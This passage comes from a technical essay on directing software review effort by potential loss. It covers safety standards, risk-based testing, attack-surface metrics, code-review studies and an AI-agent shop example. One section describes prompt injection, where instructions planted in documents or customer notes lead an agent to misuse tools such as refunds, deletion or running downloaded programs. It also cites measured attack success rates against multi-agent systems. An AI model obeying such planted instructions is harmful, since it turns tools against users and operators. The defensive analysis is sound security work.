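The levels only make sense if a less carefully checked component can't interfere with a more carefully checked one. Otherwise, a fault in a level D program might overwrite a level A program's memory or use up its processor time, wasting the extra work done on the level A program. Engineers prevent this by partitioning, or confining each component to its own resources. Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction of DO-178C includes an objective for the integrity of partitions even at level D. The alternative is to review all components that share resources at the highest level any of them requires.

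*Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, by Graydon and Holloway, describes car radios that turn up their own volume as the car speeds up. The radio needs a data link to the engine's control units, and an attacker might use that link to reach the lights or brakes. Reviewers who judged the radio by its purpose would give it little scrutiny.

The shop's log viewer might be in the same position. If it connects to the database with a password that also allows deletion, a fault in it could wipe the order table, and the viewer's $1,000 loss estimate is wrong. Giving it a read-only password takes a few minutes and would justify the low rating. Partitioning keeps faults in one program from corrupting another, but separate passwords and processes aren't enough for the retriever. The shop deliberately passes the retriever's text into the model's conversation, where it can influence a call to the refund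 tool.

### Do the standards prevent harm?

A standard records what its writers agreed was good practice. Neither that agreement nor wide adoption is evidence that the practice prevents harm. The agreement is broad, and regulators continue to extend it. For example, the UK's Military Aviation Authority scales its scrutiny of some uncrewed aircraft partly to the assessed risk to people's lives (MAA, 2025).

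Graydon and Holloway, who worked at NASA, found little compelling evidence that software safety standards are effective overall. Aviation has an excellent safety record, which defenders of the standards usually cite, but the standards may not be the cause. Careful developers might produce safe software and also happen to conform to the standard. Accidents caused by software are so rare that many applications aren't used enough to measure how often they occur. Assessors also interpret the same standard differently, and a standard that worked for older, simpler systems may not work for more autonomous ones.

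DO-178C provides little basis for judging whether its objectives are sufficient. Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct the argument that meeting the objectives makes software safe. For many steps, they found no reason in the guidance or its supporting document why the listed objectives should suffice, so they could only state that the objectives did. Readers therefore cannot determine from the document why level C should have 62 objectives instead of 50, or whether the extra work at level A is worthwhile.

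Aviation's safety record is also hard to use as evidence for consequence weighting because, even if DO-178C as a whole prevents accidents, the grading may contribute little to that. Level C software has to meet 62 of the 71 objectives, so the good record might come from the work that levels A, B and C share. To test the grading, researchers would have to compare it with a plan that spread the same effort evenly, and they can't make that comparison from the safety record alone.

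Checking conformance can also miss the decisions that matter most. DO-178C mainly addresses whether software meets its requirements, and it doesn't cover the analysis of whether those requirements are safe. Graydon and Holloway cite some evidence that faulty requirements are a bigger problem than faulty implementation. If the shop's specification for the refund tool omits lost confirmations, a reviewer could find that the tool meets every requirement even though it can pay a customer twice.

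Participants in a 2014 workshop organized by Graydon and Holloway suggested that a standard might also work by teaching developers good habits, keeping incompetent firms out of the business, or giving certifiers the power to refuse an unsafe design. Several thought that the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without any standard. These benefits are plausible reasons to have a standard, but they have little to do with how it divides effort between components. On that question, the standards mainly show that grading by consequence is workable, since large organizations have run projects this way for decades.

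### Risk-based testing

Commercial teams outside regulated industries often use a looser method called risk-based testing. They estimate each function's risk exposure by multiplying the probability that it will fail by the impact of the failure. They test the functions with the highest exposure first and most thoroughly, perhaps with every error condition and unusual input they can think of. Functions with the lowest exposure may get one quick check, or none if time runs out. Unlike the software matrix in MIL-STD-882E, risk-based testing gives new or tangled code extra attention because it is more likely to fail.

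The scores usually come from the judgment of developers, testers and people who know the business. Amland's much-cited *Risk-based testing* (2000) applied the method to a banking application. Amland estimated the probability of failure from indicators such as how new, large and complex a function was and how well it was designed. The impact was the average of the cost to the customer and the cost to the software's vendor. Because of this averaging, a mistaken payment that ruins a customer but costs the vendor little would score only halfway up the scale.

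Multiplying scores can also go wrong when the scale is short. Suppose the shop's staff score probability and impact from 1 to 5, keeping the order of the earlier estimates.

| Component | Probability score | Impact score | Exposure score | Expected loss from the earlier estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund-and-email tool | 2 | 4 | 8 | $10,000 |
| Document retriever | 3 | 2 | 6 | $1,000 |
| Cleanup job | 1 | 5 | 5 | $50,000 |
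| Log viewer | 4 | 1 | 4 | $300 |

The cleanup job ranks third, behind a retriever with one-fiftieth of its expected loss. Each score is defensible, but the cleanup job's possible loss is a thousand times the log viewer's, and the scale reduces that difference to a factor of five. The staff could avoid this problem by multiplying rough estimates of probability and dollar loss. Or they could set a minimum rating for severe failures, as the Department of Defense does in its general risk matrix, where a Catastrophic hazard always rates at least medium unless engineers have eliminated it.

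Most of the published evidence that risk-based testing works comes from case studies. Amland's case study covered one project, so it couldn't show how the same application would have fared under a different test plan. Felderer and Ramler (2014), in *Integrating risk-based testing in industrial test processes*, studied how an industrial project could adopt the method. They identified two potential benefits, faster detection of defects and, as a result, an earlier release. They also found that the method needs risk to vary across the software; a ranking is of little use when everything ranks about the same. The main difficulties included getting reliable risk scores for a complex system and finding experts with time to provide them.

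Felderer and Ramler's later study, *Risk orientation in software testing processes of small and medium enterprises* (2016), compared practice at five small and medium-sized companies with that of large firms. The smaller companies used informal ideas of risk to save testing time and money. That aim is reasonable, but a company can achieve it without reducing its risk of serious loss. Erdogan and colleagues reviewed the wider literature in *Approaches for the combined use of risk analysis and testing* (2014) and found that most of the proposed approaches had no evaluation.

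Case studies of this kind have a weakness that more case studies wouldn't fix. The people who assign the scores often run the tests too, and they test the high-scoring functions hardest, so they would tend to find more defects in those functions even if the scores were random. To check the scores, a team would need to spend the same effort on a sample of low-scoring functions, or track all the functions after release. Both methods would test the probability scores but do little to test the impact scores, because severe failures are too rare for one company to observe many.

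Testers can fairly answer some of these criticisms. No company can afford to run the same project twice, and testers who don't score risks still have to decide what to test first. Writing the scores down at least lets colleagues challenge them. For example, someone in the shop's accounts department might point out that the backup has never worked, which would matter more than refining the scale. This is a good reason to write the scores down, but it doesn't show that the resulting plan prevents more loss than an experienced tester's unaided judgment.

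Defects are also the easiest outcome for teams to count, whereas the losses that testing prevented can't be observed. But a team can estimate the loss each defect would have caused and add up those estimates instead of counting defects. The estimates would be more convincing if they came from people who hadn't chosen what to test.

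## Attack-surface metrics: measuring exposure and possible damage

The scores in risk-based testing come from people's judgment. Security researchers have tried to estimate part of the risk from the code instead, by measuring where an attacker can reach a program and what the attacker could do from there. A program's attack surface consists of the parts through which an attacker can send data in or get data out.

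Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced the idea of an attack surface informally, and Howard, Pincus and Wing used it to compare seven versions of Windows. They listed 20 features that attackers had often used and weighted each one. *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing, 2007) explains that this method took expert knowledge of Windows and a long record of attacks on it. Manadhata and Wing wanted a method that would work on other programs without such a record.

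### How the metric works

An entry point is a function that receives data from outside the program, and an exit point is one that sends data out. Either can be direct or indirect. The shop's document retriever is a direct entry point because it reads stored documents. A function that then shortens the text for the model is an indirect entry point. The refund function is both an entry point and an exit point because it sends an amount to the payment company and receives a confirmation.

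The attack surface also includes channels, such as network connections, and untrusted data items, which are files or records that the program shares with outsiders. An attacker who can't call a function directly may still be able to write to a file that the function reads later.

Manadhata and Wing weight each function, channel and data item by its damage potential-effort ratio, which is the harm an attacker could do with it divided by the work needed to gain access to it. A function's damage potential depends on its privilege, the permissions it runs with, because an attacker who takes over the function gains them. A channel's damage potential depends on its protocol, and a data item's depends on its type. The effort depends on the access rights the attacker must have first. The result is three totals, one each for functions, channels and data.

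Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) applied the method to two file-transfer servers, Wu-FTPD and ProFTPD, in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*. They gave a function a privilege value of 5 if it runs as root, the account with full control of a Unix machine, and 3 if it runs as an ordinary user. The access value was 3 if the attacker had to log in as a user, and 1 for guests, anonymous users and people who hadn't logged in. Wu-FTPD's score for functions is calculated as follows:

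| Functions run as | Access the attacker needs | Entry and exit points | Ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | User login | 11 | 5/3 | 18.33 |
| Root | None | 39 | 5/1 | 195.00 |
| Ordinary user | User login | 14 | 3/3 | 14.00 |
| Ordinary user | Anonymous | 14 | 3/1 | 42.00 |
| Ordinary user | Guest | 41 | 3/1 | 123.00 |
| **Total** | | | | **392.33** |

Half the score comes from the 39 entry and exit points that run as root and are open to anyone. ProFTPD scores lower, which makes it the safer server on this measure. Manadhata and colleagues report its score as 312.99, but applying the same arithmetic to their printed counts gives 322.

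The ratio resembles expected loss, with damage potential in place of the loss and low effort in place of a high probability. The *Formal Model* calls the method analogous to risk modeling. But the score doesn't measure defects, and Manadhata and colleagues say that a large attack surface doesn't imply many vulnerabilities. They use the ratio mainly to estimate which parts attackers are likely to use, on the assumption that attackers prefer powerful functions. Their damage potential covers only technical impact, such as gaining permissions, and leaves out lost money, although the framework would allow for it.

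### How far to trust the weights

The analysts chose the privilege values 5, 4 and 3 themselves, with the 4 assigned to a special account that ProFTPD uses. To see how much this choice matters, Manadhata and colleagues kept the order of the levels and varied the gaps between them. With a gap of 2 between privilege levels and 17 between access levels, Wu-FTPD scores 444.6 and ProFTPD 349.7. With gaps of 17 and 6 respectively, Wu-FTPD scores 1,672.1 and ProFTPD 1,785.3, so the ranking reverses.

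The ranking reverses because of ProFTPD's special account, which ranks between root and an ordinary user. Functions that run under this account count for little more than an ordinary user's when the privilege gap is small, but add a great deal when it is large. Manadhata and colleagues recommend a medium gap, so that both privilege and access affect the result, but in that range the choice of access values decides which of the two servers looks safer. The ranking was much more stable for two mail servers they compared, because one had far more entry and exit points than the other.

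They tested the assumptions behind the metric in two ways. First, they surveyed twenty experienced Linux administrators, of whom 70% agreed that the ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use a part of the system, and 20% disagreed. Ninety percent accepted privilege as a sign of possible damage, but only 45% accepted a channel's protocol or a data item's type. Those who objected said that the damage depends on the functions that process the data.

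The second test used 110 Microsoft security bulletins from 2004 to 2006, which gave 202 observations. Vulnerabilities in functions with higher privilege tended to have higher severity ratings, and those that required more access tended to have lower ones. However, Microsoft considers an attack's impact and difficulty when it sets these ratings. The result therefore shows that Microsoft's experts and the metric's designers care about similar things, not that the metric predicts attacks or losses. Manadhata and colleagues left the comparison of whole scores with real attacks to future work, but they give a few examples, including the Sasser worm. It spread through a Windows interface that was open to everyone and didn't affect Windows Server 2003, where only local administrators could use that interface.

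A lower score can also mean a less safe system. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) gives the example of uninstalling security software, which reduces the attack surface. Removing the page where staff approve large refunds would lower the shop's score in the same misleading way.

### Tests against known vulnerabilities

*Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (Theisen, Herzig and colleagues, 2015) presents a way to estimate the attack surface without weights. A stack trace is a record of the functions a program was running when it crashed. If a user's activity led to the crash, users can reach that code, and an attacker probably can too. In Windows 8, 48.4% of the binaries (the compiled files that make up the system) appeared in crash traces, and they contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. On average, a binary in the traces had about 19 times as many known vulnerabilities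 as one outside them.

Some kinds of crash gave a much shorter list of binaries. Binaries that appeared in crashes in the kernel, the core of the operating system, made up only 7.1% of the total but contained 40.6% of vulnerabilities. Those that appeared in crashes Microsoft's testers caused by feeding in malformed data made up 0.9% of the total and contained 14.9% of vulnerabilities.

Theisen's *Automated Attack Surface Approximation* reports a trial on individual source files in the Firefox browser. The 8.4% of files that appeared in crash traces held 72.1% of the known vulnerabilities, and about one in 18 of these files had a known flaw. Keeping only the files that appeared in at least 140 traces raised this to one in six but reduced coverage to 41.4% of the vulnerabilities. In a later Firefox study, *Risk-based attack surface approximation* (Theisen, Murphy and Williams, 2017), it took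 15.8% of the files to cover 73.6% of the vulnerabilities.

These results are useful to a team that can't review all of its code. They may overstate how well the method works, though, because researchers can only count vulnerabilities that someone has found. Theisen notes that attackers already use crash traces to decide where to probe. Flaws in code that never crashes may therefore have attracted less attention.

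Another way to rank code is by its distance from the attack surface. Munaiah and Meneely (2016), in *Beyond the Attack Surface*, did this for FFmpeg, which converts audio and video, and Wireshark, which inspects network traffic. They used each program's call graph, a map of which functions call which others. For every function, they found the smallest number of calls between it and each entry point, then averaged these numbers. They did the same for exit points and for "dangerous points", which are functions that make risky requests to the operating system, such as changing a file's owner.

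Functions that later needed a security fix were closer to all three than other functions were, in 15 of 16 FFmpeg releases and all seven Wireshark releases. The difference was mostly medium in FFmpeg (at least 0.5 standard deviations) and mostly large in Wireshark (at least 0.8 standard deviations). It was small when whole files were compared instead of functions.

The distances were much less useful for choosing which functions to review. Munaiah and Meneely combined them with function size, the number of calls to and from each function, and a simulation of an attacker wandering through the call graph. Only 1.6% of the functions their model flagged in FFmpeg, and 3.3% in Wireshark, had a known vulnerability, so a reviewer would have to read about 64 flagged functions in FFmpeg, or 30 in Wireshark, to find one. The model also missed 45% of the vulnerable functions in FFmpeg and 40% in Wireshark.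 Flagged functions were still more likely to be vulnerable than functions picked at random, since under 1% of FFmpeg's functions were vulnerable. The model also did somewhat better than one using size and calls alone, for which 1.1% of flagged functions in FFmpeg and 2.5% in Wireshark were vulnerable.

### Where flaws are and how much they cost

All of these studies count vulnerabilities without weighting them by harm, so they help to estimate the probability *p* in the allocation rule but not the loss *c*. The 5.4% of Windows vulnerabilities outside the crash traces would account for as much loss as the other 94.6% if each caused about 18 times as much on average. Theisen and colleagues give no loss figures, so we can't tell whether they do. In the shop, by comparison, the largest possible loss is a thousand times the smallest.

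This would matter less if harmful code were usually close to exposed code. Munaiah and Meneely found that the average distances to entry, exit and dangerous points had correlations of at least 0.97 with one another. They conclude that the three kinds of point tend to lie close together and that measuring one distance may be enough. If so, a reviewer who started from the inputs would read mostly the same functions as one who started from the dangerous calls.

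But the correlation may partly be an artifact. Munaiah and Meneely let paths run both ways along each call, because a function returns data to its caller. Nearly all the functions in each program then belong to one connected network. Functions near the middle of such a network are, on average, closer to all the others than functions at the edge are, so average distances to almost any two widely scattered sets of functions would be correlated. Measuring the distance to a random set of functions as well would help check this. If that also had a correlation near 0.97, the original result would be little evidence about dangerous calls in particular.

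In both programs, the dangerous points are those an attacker could use to gain control of the computer. Neither program pays refunds or manages a shop's orders, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that costly effects lie near the inputs.

### When a message can reach every tool

For agents there is a more direct reason to expect inputs and effects to be close. An agent reads outside text in the same context in which it chooses its actions, so something it reads can redirect what it does (*PACE*, 2026). Attackers exploit this by planting instructions in text that the model will read, a technique called prompt injection. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) give the example of a coding assistant that downloads a project from the web. If the project's description contains an instruction to download and run a malicious program, the model may pass that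 instruction to its command-line tool. They advise operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

On that assumption, one successful injection gives the attacker every available tool. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes GitHub's official MCP server, which offers more than 90 tools. These include `get_pull_requests`, which is fairly harmless, and `delete_file`. An attacker who gets instructions into text that the agent reads can try to use either.

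Distance from an entry point therefore does little to distinguish one tool from another. In the shop, every tool call takes the same route from the model to the dispatcher, so the refund function and the cleanup job are equally close to a customer's message. The harness's rules do distinguish them. The shop could withhold the cleanup job from conversations with customers, or require staff to approve each deletion. Either rule would increase the effort an attacker needs, so reviewers have to read the tool lists and permission rules to learn what an outsider can reach.

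A call graph alone isn't enough, because a dispatcher often looks up a function by name while the program is running, and software that analyzes the code may miss the connection. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing data through MCP servers, lists this kind of dispatch among its limitations. The model is a bigger obstacle. Security tools often track untrusted data from its source to a risky function, but a model may summarize the data, translate it or let it influence a later decision without repeating any of it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) argues that this is why the usual methods don't transfer to agents, and proposes a way to work out which source influenced which tool call.

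Logs of real runs could help, much as crash traces did for Windows. Crash traces would miss many of the shop's worst errors, because a refund to the wrong person doesn't cause a crash. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) suggests recording how data moves while an agent works. Reviewers could then treat a warning as more urgent if the model's output reached a command line, and less urgent if neither a user nor the model ever influenced the value it concerns. But an attacker may find a route that no ordinary run has taken.

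In an agent, the code most exposed to attack is largely the same code that can do the most damage. *Agent Audit* (2026), which presents a security scanner for agent software, gives warnings inside tool functions a starting confidence of 0.90, compared with 0.55 for ordinary functions, because tool functions handle input written by the model. Tool functions are also the ones that send money and delete records. A path from an input to a risky function isn't yet a vulnerability. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) treats such paths as candidates until further checks confirm that untrusted data gets through and that an attacker could exploit the path.

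Still, this selects every tool and doesn't settle which to review first. If an attacker can reach every tool with the same effort, the damage potential-effort ratio ranks them by damage potential alone. The more reviewers accept that untrusted text can reach any tool, the more the order of review has to depend on the damage each tool could do.

### Measuring damage by its effects

Operating-system privilege is a poor measure of those consequences. Suppose the shop's four components all run under one ordinary account and a customer needs no login to send a message. With the 2007 values, every entry and exit point in all four components scores 3, so reading the delivery terms gets the same score as deleting the orders.

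If damage potential were measured by possible loss instead, the scores would differ as widely as the shop's estimated losses. They would also reflect reversibility, because a tested backup would lower the cleanup job's score without changing its privilege.

The new measure would be more relevant to the shop's decision but harder to check. An analyst can read a function's privilege from the code and the system's settings, but has to estimate the loss. Such judgments can easily differ, as the earlier attempt to label 148 tools by reversibility showed.

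*A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces* (2021) used vulnerability reports to widen the definition of an attack surface to include what attackers target as well as where they get in. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents by counting the tools rated medium or high risk that the agent can see at each step. This count treats `transfer_funds` and `update_event` as equally severe, so the paper also reports a version weighted by each tool's risk. The shop could lower either score by hiding the cleanup job during conversations about refunds. Hiding tools can also stop an agent from doing its work, so the paper measures how often a legitimate task fails because the agent never saw the tool it needed.

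### The OpenClaw measurement

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, made a more elaborate attempt. OpenClaw is a system that people host themselves, in which one or more agents can run commands and use other software. Their formula for its attack surface is

*A* = Σ *P · I · γ · λ*

The sum covers every route into the system, such as network ports and tool interfaces. *P* is the probability that an attack through that route succeeds. *I* is the share of the system's resources, credentials and other objects that a successful attacker can reach. *γ* compares the system's privilege after the attack with its privilege before, and *λ* reflects how long the route stays open. Jamshidi and colleagues scale all four to lie between 0 and 1.

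They estimate *P* by running scripted attacks many times and counting successes. This improves on assigning numbers to access levels, although a script doesn't adapt as a human attacker would.

The other terms don't measure harm very well. Since *I* is a share of what an attacker can reach, a thousand product photos could outweigh one table of orders. The privilege in *γ* depends on how many credentials and kinds of action are available, so a tool that reads orders adds as much as one that deletes them. *λ* describes how long the weakness lasts rather than how long the damage does, so it doesn't measure irreversibility. An attacker needs only a few seconds to delete a table that has no backup.

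Jamshidi and colleagues report the entropy of *A*, which measures how evenly the risk is spread across routes, but not the total *A* or the values for individual routes. The entropy rose from 0.42 in normal use to 0.71 under attack, and was 0.55 with defenses in place. If every route became ten times as dangerous, the entropy wouldn't change. A reviewer can't use these figures to determine how large the risk is or which route to examine first.

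Their success rates are more informative, but puzzling. Attacks succeeded in 24% of trials against one agent. When the system carried out an action that any of its agents proposed, the rate was 57% with three agents and 86% with seven. Both are within a percentage point of what would be expected if attacks succeeded independently against each agent 24% of the time. When the system required at least half the agents to propose the same action, the rate was 33% with three agents and 48% with seven.

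These results don't fit together. If an attack succeeds against each of three agents 24% of the time, it succeeds against 0.72 agents on average. But if it succeeds against at least one agent 57% of the time and at least two 33% of the time, the average must be at least 0.90. The agents may have been easier to fool in groups, but Jamshidi and colleagues don't say so. They also write in their limitations that they considered only the rule that lets any single agent act, which contradicts their report of the second test. Requiring agreement plausibly makes an attack harder, but the exact rates are a weak basis for a risk estimate.

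### The case for starting from the inputs

The basic argument for input-first review is that malicious users can exploit only the flaws they can reach. Theisen and colleagues conclude that a flaw no outsider can reach deserves lower priority, at least until someone changes the code or its configuration. Their Windows result supports this, because the half of the binaries that reviewers could postpone contained about one in twenty of the known vulnerabilities.

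A supporter of this approach can make a stronger argument when the system is an agent. GitHub's server has more than 90 tools, but outsiders' text may come in through only a few of them. A reviewer who found a way to neutralize malicious instructions there would protect every tool, including those whose dangers nobody had recognized and those added after the review. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, almost all programs that connect to MCP servers enable new tools while running, so a list of dangerous effects can quickly go out of date. It is also usually easier to establish whether outsiders can write to a document than to estimate a loss, and the estimate might be wrong by a factor of ten.

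Reviewers can't yet reliably stop malicious instructions where they enter. If they could, this argument would be close to decisive. A retriever that fetches a page containing a planted instruction is working correctly, so reviewers who read its code more closely may find nothing to fix. Dehghantanha and Homayoun judge that cleaning up the input and separating it from trusted instructions help but aren't yet reliable. In Jamshidi and colleagues' tests, defenses clearly lowered the risk from attacks that tried to confuse the model about its role, but made almost no difference to hidden instructions. The detection rate *k* is therefore likely to be low at the inputs. It is probably higher at the permission check, where a reviewer can see that a rule is missing.

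Inputs are also harder to list than they seem. *Unsafe by Flow* warns that a tool's output may later re-enter the model's prompt or another tool call. For example, a customer could put an instruction in a delivery note, and the model might first read it weeks later, when an employee asks about the logs. The shop would therefore have to count its order notes, old emails, log entries and every reply from the payment company as inputs, which may make the list of inputs as long as the list of effects.

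Exposure should nevertheless affect the order of review, because it changes the probability of harm. Suppose the shop let only a timer start the cleanup job, and this cut the chance of a harmful defect by a factor of 19, the difference in known vulnerabilities between Windows binaries inside and outside the crash traces. The job's expected loss would fall from $50,000 to about $2,600, below the refund tool's $10,000, so the refund tool should be reviewed first. But the Windows figure covers only flaws that an attacker could exploit. If the timer starts a job with the wrong age limit, the job will delete the orders without any attacker, and a reviewer who started from the inputs might never open the job's file.

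## Where reviewers look and what they miss

To use the allocation rule, the shop needs a detection rate for each component, and so far it has had to guess. Studies of code review offer some evidence. In a code review, colleagues read and comment on a developer's proposed change before it becomes part of the program. An auditor reads whole components and not just the latest changes, but both methods depend on people noticing mistakes as they read.

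Nearly all of the evidence is observational. Researchers looked for patterns in old reviews or failure reports, so they can show that reviewers missed more defects in some circumstances but usually can't show why. The exception is a controlled experiment on the order in which reviewers see files.

### Defects caught and missed in Chromium OS

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one, all from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. They found the successful reviews by searching the comments in 404,878 reviews for 105 words such as "overflow" and "permission", then reading the promising ones. They found the unsuccessful reviews by tracing security bugs that developers later fixed to the changes that introduced them, then looking up the reviews that had approved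 those changes.

The two groups contained very different kinds of defect. These are some of the larger categories:

| Kind of defect | Caught | Missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 | 100% |
| Failure to release a resource | 71 | 4 | 95% |
| Poor coordination between parallel tasks | 109 | 13 | 89% |
| Mishandled errors and other exceptional conditions | 58 | 22 | 73% |
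| Exposure of a resource to the wrong party | 15 | 35 | 30% |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 | 12% |
| Faulty checking of input | 9 | 72 | 11% |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 | 5% |

Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tended to catch defects visible in a few lines and to miss those that required running the code or understanding a larger part of it. A reviewer can recognize a dangerous function by its name, but can't tell from a permission check alone whether another route bypasses it.

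The percentages aren't detection rates, because the two groups came from separate searches and neither includes defects that nobody has noticed yet. Comparisons between kinds of defect are more reliable, though the search words may have favored some kinds. The odds that reviewers had caught a defect were about 19 times as high for mishandled errors as for faulty access control. The search words included the names of several dangerous functions, which helps explain the perfect score in the first row. But they also included "permission", "privilege" and "authenticate", so the choice of words is less likely to explain the low score for access control.

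Two of the kinds of fault that reviewers mostly missed matter a great deal to the shop. A parser that turns a truncated request into an order to delete everything has an input-checking fault, and a permission check that overlooks the cleanup job has an access-control fault. A missing permission rule may still be easier to spot than a planted instruction is to neutralize, as the previous section suggested, but it isn't easy to spot. A reviewer sees the lines a change touches, and a rule that nobody wrote isn't among them. An auditor who lists every tool and then looks for the rule that covers it should have a better chance of finding the gap.

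Paul and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict whether a review caught its defect. The model scores a randomly chosen successful review above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 91% of the time. Its pseudo-R², a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, is 0.64. Both figures describe the reviews used to build the model, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

Reviewers were more likely to miss a defect when the change touched more directories, and this was the strongest predictor. The odds of catching a defect were 4.55 times as high when the change was a bug fix. Reviewers who had done a large share of a file's earlier reviews also did better. But those who had done more reviews overall did worse, and having more reviewers made no significant difference. Paul and colleagues suggest that people who review a lot may get tired or hurry, or that finding security defects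 takes a skill that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. The project may also have given its most experienced reviewers the hardest changes, which could produce the same pattern.

In the shop, the path to a deletion may run through several directories, and the Chromium OS reviewers did worst at that kind of review. The whole path is still worth following, because a reviewer who reads only one file can't find a fault in how several files fit together. But the shop should expect a low detection rate and plan its hours accordingly.

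### Most findings concern maintainability

Security defects are a small part of what reviewers report. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified the findings from nine reviews at a software company and 23 by student groups. Excluding false alarms, 77% of the company's findings and 85% of the students' were maintainability problems, such as unclear names, missing comments or misplaced functions. Fixing these makes code easier to understand or change but doesn't alter what it does.

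Comments are an imperfect guide to what a review achieves, because developers ignore some of them. Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, therefore classified the changes developers made during reviews. They looked at more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to do code reviews and found only two that consistently reviewed every change. In three samples from those two projects, totalling over 1,400 changes, 69% to 81% of changes concerned maintainability.

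Both studies are observational, and neither shows that reviewers preferred trivial matters to serious ones. Developers at the company and in the student groups had tested their code before review, so they had probably removed many of the defects that affect what the code does. Researchers would need to know how many of these defects remained to tell whether reviewers overlooked them.

Maintainability also matters. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two versions of a system that did the same things. Adding a feature took 28% longer in the less maintainable version, and fixing errors took 36% longer. Still, if the shop's reviewers reported that they had found and fixed forty problems, that would be weak evidence that customers' money was safer, since about thirty of the problems might be unclear names and missing comments.

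Beller and colleagues come closest to testing whether reviewers concentrate on the parts that matter most. One project they studied was ConQAT, a program for monitoring software quality. People believed that its core engine got more rigorous reviews than the parts that connect it to programmers' editing tools. In 973 tasks, Beller and colleagues found no significant evidence that reviews of critical parts led to more changes. But programmers may have written the critical parts more carefully, in which case a stricter review could still have found little to change.

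### Attention falls as the list goes on

Common review tools such as GitHub and Gerrit list files alphabetically. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined 219,476 proposed changes to 138 Java projects. Files near the top of the list got more comments than files near the bottom, even after allowing for the number of changed lines and whether a file contained tests. This part of the study was observational, so something else about the later files could explain the difference.

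Fregnan and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 106 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed five short files. The first and last files each contained a planted defect, and the two files were swapped for a randomly chosen half of the participants. One defect denied a discount to some customers who were entitled to it. Of the participants who saw that file first, 61% found the defect, compared with 36% of those who saw it last, a 64% reduction in the odds. The other defect doubled the shipping cost to the UK. When its file came first, 52% of participants found it, compared with 43% when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

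The experiment assigned the order at random, so it is good evidence that position caused the difference for the first defect. Even though the files were only 44 to 63 lines long, 30 of the 106 participants found neither defect. Most participants thought position had made no difference to them, so asking reviewers whether they read everything with equal care is unlikely to reveal the problem.

The effect on finished software may be much smaller. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 proposed changes from 182 projects and checked which files developers later modified in a bug fix. The share of files modified this way rose only from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. This is a loose measure of whether a review missed something, because a developer may change a file while fixing a bug that began elsewhere.

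Rahman and colleagues found a clearer pattern in the number of files. Each additional file in a change lowered the odds that any given file would get a comment by about 8.7%. In a change with twenty files, those odds are about a fifth of those in a change with two.

If the shop's files had the same names as its components, an alphabetical list would put the cleanup job first and the refund tool last, after the log viewer. First place happens to be a good position for the cleanup job, but nobody chose the order for that reason. With almost no extra work, the shop could put the refund tool second or give it to a different reviewer on a different day.

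### Catastrophic failures and error handling

The code-review studies count defects without measuring how much harm they did. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) starts from the harm instead, using a random sample of 198 failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data. It classes 48 of these as catastrophic because they cut off all or most users or lost all or most of their data.

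In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected an error that needn't have been serious and then handled it wrongly. In one case, the database HBase was splitting a table that had grown too large into new parts. It removed its record of the old part and then failed to create the new ones. The error-handling code only logged a message, and the data was lost.

Mishandled errors contributed to only 25% of the other failures. These figures imply that more than half of the failures involving a mishandled error were catastrophic, compared with about 3% of the rest. The gap may be smaller in other kinds of software. Yuan and colleagues cite a study of an IBM operating system in the 1980s, in which faulty error recovery caused 21% of all failures and 36% of high-impact failures. Their own study is also observational, and it leaves out errors that the software handled correctly, since nobody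 reported those as failures.

Many of the mistakes were simple. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the error-handling code only wrote to a log, shut down the whole system in response to too broad a class of errors, or still contained a note such as "TODO". In another 23%, any test that ran the faulty code would have exposed the problem. Defects in error handling often seem easy to find once somebody looks, which is consistent with the results from Chromium OS, where reviewers had caught most of the mishandled errors in the sample.

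Yuan and colleagues give several reasons why developers don't look closely at error handling. Some developers think the errors don't matter or can't happen. One HBase developer had written "Will never happen" beside an error that could happen and could have caused data loss. Errors from other people's code are often hard to understand, and new features take priority when a deadline is near. These explanations come from remarks in the code and conversations with developers, so they show that such attitudes exist but not how common they are. Yuan and colleagues found the same problem in their own checking tool, which flagged five empty error handlers when they ran it on itself.

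For the shop, this applies most obviously to the harness code that handles lost confirmations, where a plain retry can pay a customer twice. A reviewer who has found the line that sends the money should also read the code that runs when that line fails.

Yuan and colleagues recommend a similar approach to testing: start from the error handler and work backwards to a test that reaches it. Random tests seldom produce the rare sequence of events that leads to the handler.

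### What public documents reveal about agents

The evidence on AI agents comes from documents rather than reviews. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, of which 46 were research papers and 17 were other items such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. They recorded whether each document described various functions of the harness clearly, only partly, or left them unclear.

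| Function | Clear | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 | 23 |
| Checkpoints before important actions | 6 | 40 |
| Independent checks of the agent's work | 4 | 36 |
| Recovery from harmful effects | 2 | 38 |
| A way for affected people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

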